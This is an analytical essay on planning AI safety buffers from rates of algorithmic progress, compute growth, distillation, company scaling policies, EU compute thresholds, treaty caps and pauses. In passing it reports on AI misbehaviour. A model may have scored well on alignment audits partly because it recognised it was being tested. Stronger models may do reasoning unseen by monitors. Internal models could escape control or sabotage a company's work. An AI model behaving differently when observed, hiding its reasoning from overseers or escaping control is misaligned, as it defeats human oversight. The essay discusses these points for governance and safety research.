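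The Firefox test supports Papadatos on one point. A browser maker has to keep publishing fixes, and attackers can use each one to find the flaw it repairs. If a model can write an exploit before users install the update, years of preparation don't remove the problem, though faster updates would reduce it. By contrast, a stockpile of protective equipment or a system for screening DNA orders keeps working after the capability has spread.

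For capabilities without a good defence, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare to substantially delay their spread, including by tightening control of access to compute. This would be difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can control. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much more dangerous.

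### Which catch-up rate to plan for

The published best guesses are 10x a year from Epoch AI and 20x from MIRI's Scher. Neither is a good planning figure, because a planner who uses a best guess has roughly even odds of being late, which is much worse than being early. Assuming too high a rate wastes some money on defences that are ready early, while assuming too low a rate lets attackers get the capability before the defences are ready.

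Averaging the waiting times is a poor way to size the buffer. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability is equally likely to fall 3x or 60x a year. A 1,000-fold cost gap would then close in either 6.3 or 1.7 years, an average of 4.0. A defence that takes four years would be more than two years late half the time.

An average over capabilities or followers is also misleading, because the buffer ends when the fastest follower in the class succeeds. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap had ranged from four months to 14. Compute requirements probably also fall faster for narrow skills, the ones that distillation transfers most easily.

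A cautious planner should therefore use a rate near the top of the plausible range, about 60x a year. This is slightly above the upper end of Epoch AI's 80% interval (50x) and well below the upper end of Scher's (200x). I chose it for caution, not because it matches Scher's 60x average, which relied heavily on one implausible trend. At this rate, the wait for a 1,000-fold gap is 1.7 years, or 1.6 with cheaper hardware. If the true rate were 200x, the wait would be 1.3 years, so the planner would have overestimated it by less than five months. Planning for 3x when the true rate is 60x would overestimate the wait by more than four and a half years.

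A lower rate may be justified when acting early does serious harm, for example by cutting researchers off from useful tools. Starting early on stockpiles, screening and better security rarely does such harm. For a capability that open-weight developers are likely to publish, the planner should ignore the 1.7 years and start from the shortest observed lag, about three months.

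## Sizing a buffer against jumps at the frontier

A developer's best models approach a danger threshold because its methods improve and it uses more compute. The size of a frontier buffer therefore depends on the frontier rate multiplied by growth in actual compute, not on the catch-up rate.

### How far the best models move between tests

If actual compute grows by a factor *c* each year and the frontier rate is *g*, effective compute grows over *t* years by the factor

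M = (c × g)^t

The time needed for growth by a factor *M* is therefore

t = ln(M) / (ln(c) + ln(g))

With compute growing 4x a year and frontier algorithmic progress of 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year. It grows 3.5x in six months and 4x in 6.7 months. At this pace, a developer that tests twice a year has to act once a model is within 3.5x of the effective compute at which the developer expects the danger to appear.

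If Scher's catch-up rate of 20x replaced the 3x, effective compute would grow 80x a year. It would grow 8.9x in six months, and a fourfold step would take 3.8 months. The table shows the results for different efficiency gains, all with compute growing 4x a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time for a fourfold step |
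|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 1.4x | 2.0x | 12 months |
| 3x | 12x | 1.9x | 3.5x | 6.7 months |
| 10x | 40x | 2.5x | 6.3x | 4.5 months |
| 20x | 80x | 3.0x | 8.9x | 3.8 months |

A developer that counts only operations is using the first row. It would expect a fourfold step to take a year, but at a frontier rate of 3x, effective compute would grow 12x in that year.

This mistake has become more serious. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These include some models that advanced the frontier, and some took much less than 10²⁶ FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure also covers reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). In 2025, Epoch AI speculatively estimated that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule that required tests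 only for training runs larger than any before would therefore have skipped most of the Claude models of 2026.

The buffer depends only on the product of the two growth factors, so a developer can measure how fast its own scores rise without knowing how much each factor contributed. Anthropic's best ECI score has recently risen 22 points a year, so an 11-point buffer would cover six months at that pace, whether the gains came from methods or from chips. Converting points into effective compute brings back the uncertainty, because 11 points equal 5x with the Llama 2 conversion and 24x with the Llama 3.1 conversion. A buffer in points is therefore more reliable when the danger threshold can be put on the same scale.

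The buffer also has to cover the time it takes to test and respond. If a developer tests after every fourfold step and waits a month for the results, effective compute grows another 1.2x during that month, and the buffer has to be about 4.9x. If the developer also needs six months to install better security and keeps training during that time, the buffer has to be about 17x. Preparing the security in advance is a less burdensome way to get the same protection than stopping so far below the threshold.

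### The cost of using the wrong rate

A developer that sizes this buffer with the catch-up rate tests too often. If effective compute grows 12x a year and the developer plans for 80x, it will test every 3.8 months, when effective compute has grown only 2.2x since the last test. It will run about three rounds of tests a year when two would be enough. The extra rounds take staff time and may delay releases, and hurried evaluators may test less thoroughly, but the mistake does not cause a dangerous model to go unnoticed.

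The reverse mistake is much worse. A government that uses a frontier rate of 3x a year to plan for the spread of a capability will expect a follower to need 6.3 years to close a 1,000-fold compute gap. If the compute requirement falls 20x a year, the follower will need 2.3 years, and defences built to the government's schedule will be four years late.

Using the catch-up rate to size the frontier buffer is safe only if the frontier rate is lower, which may no longer be true. If Anthropic's compute grew 4.5x a year, its recent scores imply a frontier rate of 7x to 16x a year. At that compute growth, a developer that used Epoch AI's catch-up rate of 10x as a cautious substitute would plan for effective compute to grow 45x a year, or 6.7x in six months. If the frontier rate were 16x, effective compute would grow 72x a year, or 8.5x in six months, and the buffer would be too small.

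A developer who kept the old 3x figure would be much further off. It would schedule the next test 6.7 months after the last one, leaving room for effective compute to grow 4x. If the frontier rate had risen to 20x, effective compute would have grown 11.5x by then.

Past averages are also a poor guide if AI is accelerating AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) concludes from METR's work on Anthropic that AI already speeds up research much more than expected and is itself improving faster. If ECI scores rose twice as fast, 12x growth would take six months instead of a year, and a fourfold step would take 3.3 months. A developer would have to test twice as often to keep the same buffer.

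### Effective compute in company policies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used effective compute in their early safety policies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also called for tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

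Anthropic's October 2024 revision required a full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no precise way to measure their effect. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

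At 12x a year, a fourfold increase takes 6.7 months and a sixfold increase 8.7 months, so the calendar rule would apply first in all three policies. At 80x a year, a fourfold increase takes 3.8 months. The three-month rules would still apply first, but Anthropic's six-month rule would allow growth of 8.9x, so the company would have to rely on the compute trigger.

When progress speeds up, a compute trigger brings the next test forward without anyone changing the schedule. But this works only if the developer measures its efficiency gains correctly, including those from post-training. A calendar rule is a useful backstop because it doesn't need this measurement, but it allows more growth between tests when progress speeds up. Using both rules protects against measurement errors and against faster progress.

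These multiples show how both companies first built a margin. Both have since revised their policies, so the multiples may no longer apply.

### Progress without a new base model

A developer can improve a model substantially after pretraining, sometimes at little cost. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways to do this, such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. For each, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount.

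Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Any one of these gains could therefore use up a fourfold buffer on the relevant benchmark without a new pretraining run. The gains applied to particular benchmarks, so a developer could not multiply them to get the effect on overall capability.

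That survey came out before reasoning models, which brought larger and broader gains. The table uses figures from an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
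|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, and it scored 13.9 points higher on Epoch AI's version of the index. That gain corresponds to at least an 8x increase in effective compute under any of the three Llama conversions. A fourfold buffer based on tests of GPT-4o would not have lasted until o1 came out, even though pretraining loss had not changed.

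Equal loss does not prove that two models share a base model, and some of the later models' gains come from longer reasoning at run time. Reinforcement learning can also use a great deal of compute, which a developer should include in its total. But a developer that waited for the next large pretraining run before testing again would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

What has changed since a test therefore matters more than the test's date. A new reinforcement learning method, a much longer reasoning budget or access to new tools can each justify retesting a base model that has already passed. Evaluators can also use the best available post-training and tools in the first test, so that the result is closer to what the model will eventually be able to do.

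### Why effective compute misleads for distilled models

Effective compute is a poor measure of a model that learned from a stronger one. Suppose a student takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train but performs like an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using the same methods. If the developer's last tested model had an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a trigger based on the student's own compute would not require a test, even though the student performs like a model with more than three times the tested model's effective compute.

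This matters less when the developer has already tested the teacher, because a student rarely surpasses its teacher. The trigger is more likely to fail when the teacher belongs to another company, or when the developer gives the student further reinforcement learning. A student can also keep nearly all of its teacher's ability in one subject but lose much of it in another, as DeepSeek's small models did. Its overall score may then look harmless even though it has kept a dangerous skill.

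Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would not solve the problem, because it would count everything the teacher learned, including what the student never learned. It would also treat a tiny student like a frontier model.

Distilled models can also distort the estimate of the frontier rate. A developer that calculated efficiency from the student's score would record a tenfold improvement in methods. Applying that improvement to the next large model would greatly overstate the expected jump, because the largest model may have no stronger teacher to learn from. It is better to leave distilled models out of the estimate and test them directly.

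Outsiders can have trouble knowing which models to leave out. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by training an existing model on the outputs of its larger Mythos model. If so, some of Opus 4.8's gain over the previous Opus model reflects progress that Anthropic had already made with Mythos.

### A shared limit on pretraining loss

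In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different unit for the margin. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Loss suits this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks, and may indicate capabilities that nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, while there is still time to stop. Better data and algorithms lower the loss directly, so nobody has to estimate their value in FLOP, which is the main difficulty with effective compute.

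Ajeya Cotra of METR supports tracking loss and thinks it could be used to set limits. Tenobrus, who also works at METR but was speaking personally, is unsure loss is exactly the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, objects that loss covers only pretraining and so misses at least half of what matters. He also objects that companies' numbers are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and use different training methods and datasets.

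The second objection is less serious for a company's own buffer. Mowshowitz notes that the change in loss between models in the same family matters most at first. A limit for the whole industry is harder to set, because it needs a shared test text that no developer has trained on and a way to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 show. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

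Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A safety buffer has to allow for the most a model can do, so high loss is weak evidence that a model is safe, even though low loss is good evidence that it is strong. This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements.

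Another drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, and letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. None of these need harm the finished model, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a combined capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors have a better chance of detecting the lie.

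Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intense training can amplify the effect of a badly designed reward in even one of them. As evidence, Kaplan cites automated alignment audits of four models post-trained at about the same time. The scores, where lower is better, fall as the base model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

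Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when observed. The audits compared base models of different strength. A limit would create a choice between a small model with heavy reinforcement learning and a large model with light reinforcement learning, and the audits did not compare those two.

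OpenAI has the opposite concern, that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without a written chain of reasoning as loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan replies that stronger base models also make better monitors, and that restricting only pretraining is the greater risk. Neither company has published a measurement showing which effect is larger.

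Lorica reports another problem that Anthropic raised. While a limit holds, developers could find better ways to train models. These improvements would accumulate, and the first training run after the limit rose could use all of them at once. The limit would have slowed average progress but made the next jump larger.

### What Anthropic would add

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a combined score for the finished model, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is accelerating AI research, along with how much of that work people still oversee.

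A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning, but can measure the combined score only afterwards, when the model already exists. If it relied on the combined score alone, it might cross the threshold before realizing it. It could instead use loss to forecast the finished model's score, add an allowance for reinforcement learning, and test the model at several points during post-training. The research acceleration measure tracks the pace of progress, so it can show that the interval between tests has become too long.

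Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, so that they can check unreleased models, which may be well ahead of released ones. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, 6.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. A buffer based on public models would already have shrunk by those 6.9 points before anyone outside the company could test for them.

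*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include such evaluators, risk assessments and a speed limit on AI improving itself. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that the speed limit would bar a developer, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. Either wait would give evaluators some time before a new model could contribute to the next jump, but 14 days is short for a full assessment, and people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

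### Planning for the largest jump

A buffer based on the average growth rate can fail even when the average is accurate. Suppose effective compute grows 2x, 2x and 12x in three successive intervals between tests. The average growth per interval is 3.6x (the cube root of 48). A fourfold buffer exceeds that average and holds for the first two intervals, but growth in the third is three times the buffer. That one failure may be enough to cause the harm the buffer was meant to prevent, however slow progress was in the earlier intervals.

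Real progress is uneven in this way. By Epoch AI's scores, the ECI record rose 6.0 points in just over three months, from o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 in December, compared with 3.7 points at the trend of 14 points a year. Over the next three and a half months, until Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose only 2.0 points.

Anthropic's models show a larger jump. On Anthropic's own index, its frontier had risen about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which amounts to five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend, so someone who tracked only the Opus series would have seen little departure from it.

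A single jump and a lasting acceleration require different responses. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways and suspects that both occurred, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.63 times as steep as before. For illustration, the old trend of 13.6 points a year adds 6.8 points in six months. A 5.8-point jump raises that to 12.6 points, but only in the six months when it happens. The steeper slope adds 11.1 points every six months, or 16.9 when there is also a jump. A developer can cover a rare jump with a larger buffer, but if the slope has changed, it also has to test more often or keep the larger buffer permanently.

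Anthropic's pace may have increased again. The internal models that Kaplan disclosed scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, a rise of 10.5 points in about three months. The old trend would have given 3.4. Three scores with unknown errors cannot establish a new trend, and the August model may have been unusually weak for its date. But a developer that tests every three months would need at least 10.5 points of headroom to cover another rise that large.

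Jumps are also partly predictable, because a developer knows which improvements it has not yet used in a large training run. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that Anthropic's next, larger base model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Nesov also thinks pretraining methods that became available after Fable 5 multiply effective compute by about three. If these guesses are right, the next base model will have about 15 times Fable 5's effective compute, with a factor of five from the larger run and three from the methods. OpenAI may have made a similar jump in 2026 if, as gw argues, it applied two years of stored-up research at once.

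A fourfold buffer would not cover a fifteenfold jump, but the developer can divide the jump into smaller steps. It can save the model at intervals during pretraining, give each saved version some post-training, and test it. Two fourfold steps beyond the last model tested would cover the whole jump, because together they allow a sixteenfold increase. Tests of an unfinished model may miss abilities that appear only after full post-training, so the developer still needs to allow for those gains.

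The buffer should start from the largest gain the developer could make before its next test. That estimate has to include research not yet used, planned growth in compute and future post-training, because all three can improve the same model. The average rate of frontier progress is useful for setting a normal testing schedule, but that schedule is too slow when a developer is about to combine several untried improvements in its largest training run yet. The developer then needs either more headroom or tests during the run.

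## What compute limits and pauses do to each buffer

A cap on the size of training runs stops the growth in actual compute, but better methods can still improve the best models. In the earlier example of 4x growth in compute and a frontier rate of 3x, a cap would cut the growth of effective compute from 12x a year to 3x, and a fourfold increase would take 15 months instead of 6.7. A developer that tests twice a year would then need a buffer of 1.7x rather than 3.5x.

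A follower with a small budget never trains anything near the cap and can use each new method as it becomes available, so the compute it needs to reach an existing capability keeps falling. This conclusion is calculated, since nobody has observed a binding cap, and it assumes that neither rate changes when the cap takes effect.

A cap also delays new capabilities, but by less for followers than for leaders. Suppose the largest training run today uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a dangerous capability would take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and a follower can use at most 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Without a cap, the leaders reach the capability in a year, when it takes only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a catch-up rate of 10x a year, the follower needs another 3.6 years.

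With a cap at 5 × 10²⁶, the leaders need 2.3 years and the follower needs another 3.0 years. The cap delays the leaders by 15 months and the follower by eight months, so the proliferation buffer shrinks by seven months. If the catch-up rate were 3x, the same as the frontier rate, the cap would not delay the follower. The follower would have to wait for methods to become 12,000 times as efficient, whatever the leaders were allowed to train.

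### A threshold fixed in FLOP

The EU AI Act sets a threshold for training compute rather than a cap. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10x a year, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP reaches the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after one year. At 3x a year, it takes 2.1 years. To keep covering the same capability at the 10x rate, the EU would have to lower the threshold to 10²³ FLOP within three years. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a language model as general-purpose only above that same level.

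GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 show how this can happen. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute was well above the threshold, and that Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's performance within six months using a tenth as much compute, which is below the threshold. The presumption would therefore cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download.

Kimi K2.5's legal total could be higher, because the Commission counts more than the final training run. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, it has to include the compute used to generate that data, even for samples it threw away. The developer's later work on the same base model counts too, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

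But the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher in distillation. A developer who generates 4 billion tokens with DeepSeek's R1 would count roughly 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but not the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into R1 itself. This is a reasonable measure of the compute the student's developer used, but a poor measure of what the student can do.

### Which way to move the threshold

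Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. It can also add benchmarks. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects this level to rise over time. This weighs against lowering the threshold, even though more efficient algorithms seem to call for it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is no longer advanced enough to qualify. In Toner's terms, the law targets the frontier, although its threshold is a fixed number.

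In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and their highest forecast was that 2,007 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2026. They expected capabilities to spread to cheaper models, but preferred to handle this with other rules and to lower the threshold only as a last resort.

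A single compute threshold can't follow both the frontier and a fixed capability, because the two soon require very different values. If the largest runs grow 4x a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ should rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years to follow the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10x a year, the threshold should fall to 10²³ over the same two years to follow that capability.

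A threshold of 10²⁶ now looks too high even for identifying frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Erben and colleagues had warned that their approach could fail if efficiency gains outpaced growth in compute, or if developers kept improving old base models with post-training that took little compute.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This could cover a model trained with little compute that has a dangerous skill, but somebody has to notice the model first. If its weights are already public, designation can't recall them.

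Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

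### A treaty that also limits research

Some proposals go further and ban large training runs worldwide. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* made a cap on training compute its main provision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), combines a cap with restrictions on research. Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

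The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². For models that already exist, it bans further training of more than 10²³ FLOP. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility.

The table shows how many years the compute needed for a capability would take to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to each limit, if research continued and nobody changed the limits.

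| Limit | 3x a year | 10x a year | 20x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MIRI draft, ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MIRI draft, monitoring above 10²² FLOP | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

This erosion is the main reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting research. If compute requirements fall 3x a year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capability. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. The draft relies on the older 3x estimate; at the 20x a year that MIRI published a month later, the same change would take about 11 months.

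Sudden advances are another reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, which equals about two years of progress at 3x a year. Governments would have time to adjust the limits if requirements fell steadily, but they might not after a jump like this. Scher and colleagues also worry that a different approach to AI could need far less compute.

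The draft's research restrictions affect both rates. They cover training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required", more efficient AI chips, and methods for training across scattered computers. Developers could use only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP.

Magic's 2026 result suggests that the cap would not be enough without these restrictions, because the run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model used only about a sixth of the compute the draft allows. Under the draft, the run would have needed approval from inspectors, who could have refused it if its methods weren't on the list.

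A technical body would update the limits, and its director could change them immediately in an emergency. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), such a change would last up to 30 days unless the governing council approves it. At a catch-up rate of 10x per year, compute requirements fall by a factor of about 1.2 in 30 days, so the procedure is fast enough to keep up with steady progress, if the body notices that progress.

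The draft leaves one route to existing capabilities open. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model takes less than a tenth of the compute at which the draft requires monitoring. Published models would remain available as teachers, so their skills could continue to spread to smaller models. This matters for a proliferation buffer, but less for the draft's purpose, because a student model rarely surpasses its teacher.

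### Enforcement and the cost to useful research

Algorithms are harder to inspect for than chips because a better algorithm may exist only as a few lines of code. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it is hard to verify compliance and to tell benign activity from dangerous activity. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

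The NanoGPT speedrun is a reason for doubt, because its contestants use eight H100s, half the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, and their Muon optimizer later helped train much larger models. The argument from the small number of researchers also weakens if AI systems can do the research. Scher and colleagues accept that such systems could find algorithms that make up for hardware limits, and that preventing this would require more invasive controls on how people use existing models.

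Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. The draft makes exceptions for specialised uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but many efficiency improvements are general. A method that lets a university train a useful language model cheaply can also help someone else train a dangerous one, so exceptions for particular uses cannot allow the first without helping the second.

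The draft's other drawbacks include the loss of beneficial AI capabilities, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and new powers that governments could abuse. Scher and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence is worse on all the risks that matter most. That judgment depends on how likely catastrophe is without an agreement. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely would have little reason to accept these drawbacks.

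Political support is also missing. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and giving notice of major training runs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a more modest proposal, an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, despite American resistance to international regulation.

### Pauses that others don't join

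If only the leaders pause, their rivals' models keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years before the next country catches up. These are rough guesses, though six months is consistent with the measured lags of open-weight models.

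Companies that want to slow down together may also need legal permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei has called for an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety.

Even a universal pause can fail if it ends in a sudden jump in effective compute. Suppose governments ban new frontier training runs for two years, but research makes training methods 3 times more efficient each year and companies' stock of chips grows fourfold each year. The first run after the pause could then use methods 9 times more efficient and 16 times more compute, a 144-fold increase in effective compute. Without the pause, developers would have made the same gain over two years, with tests along the way. Raising the limit on training runs in fourfold steps after the pause would restore those tests.

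Meanwhile, existing capabilities would continue to spread. At a catch-up rate of 10x a year, the compute needed for today's best capabilities would fall 100-fold over the two years. The fall might be smaller, because part of the usual catch-up rate comes from distilling new models, and there would be none to distill during a pause. Defenders would still benefit, because they could prepare for existing capabilities while no new ones appeared.

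### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer can also keep training but not release its best models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

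If outsiders can't query a model, they can't distil it, and weaker public models can't fully replace it as a teacher. If distillation would have cut a follower's compute requirement fivefold, withholding the model adds about 18 months to the wait at a catch-up rate of 3x and eight months at 10x. These estimates rest on an assumed saving, since nobody has measured the effect of withholding.

The delay could be shorter in practice. Someone could steal the weights, or the developer could use the internal model to train a smaller one and sell access to it. Outsiders could then distil the smaller model and obtain some of the internal model's skills. To protect the buffer, the developer would also have to keep dangerous skills out of the smaller model.

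Withholding a model does not slow the frontier, and it makes the frontier harder to see. The 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's best internal and best released models in November 2026 equals almost four months of progress at the company's recent pace. A government that waited for a release before starting to prepare would lose those months of preparation.

The AI Act may not help much here, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research might therefore avoid the Act's duties. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An internal model can still escape control or sabotage the company's work, and it can speed up research on its successor.

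### What automated research could do to each rate

The evidence that AI speeds up research consists mostly of surveys and expert estimates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviews the evidence available in spring 2026. Anthropic's researchers thought that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain at around 1.6x. Todd calculates that a 1.6x gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace.

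METR's guess in October was higher and implies that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The table shows the effect of such speed-ups on a frontier rate of 3x and a catch-up rate of 10x, assuming both speed up equally. If research goes *s* times as fast, a yearly factor of 3 becomes 3^s.

| Speed of research | Frontier rate | Fourfold step, compute growing 4x a year | Fourfold step, compute capped | Catch-up rate | Wait for a 1,000-fold gap |
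|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3x | 6.7 months | 15 months | 10x | 3.0 years |
| 1.2x | 3.7x | 6.2 months | 12.6 months | 16x | 2.5 years |
| 1.7x | 6.5x | 5.1 months | 8.9 months | 50x | 1.8 years |
| 2x | 9x | 4.6 months | 7.6 months | 100x | 1.5 years |

Faster research could therefore cancel much of the benefit of a cap. If research ran at about 2.3 times its normal speed, the best models would improve as fast under a cap as they did before it. A cap might even speed up research, if companies took the chips they could no longer use for large training runs and used them to run experiments and AI researchers. Monitoring how companies use their chips, as the MIRI draft proposes, would make it harder to redirect them this way.

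Whether the process would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, which Epoch AI defines as 1 if doubling the total research effort so far also doubles efficiency. Once AI does the research, returns above 1 mean that each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, because the AI workforce improves faster than the work needed for the next doubling grows. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Using 10x a year for efficiency gains instead of the old figure of 3x would raise them severalfold, but the estimates also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research.

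Epoch AI concludes that a runaway acceleration is less likely than it had thought, but still possible. It gives roughly a 15% chance that, with automated research, efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in one year.

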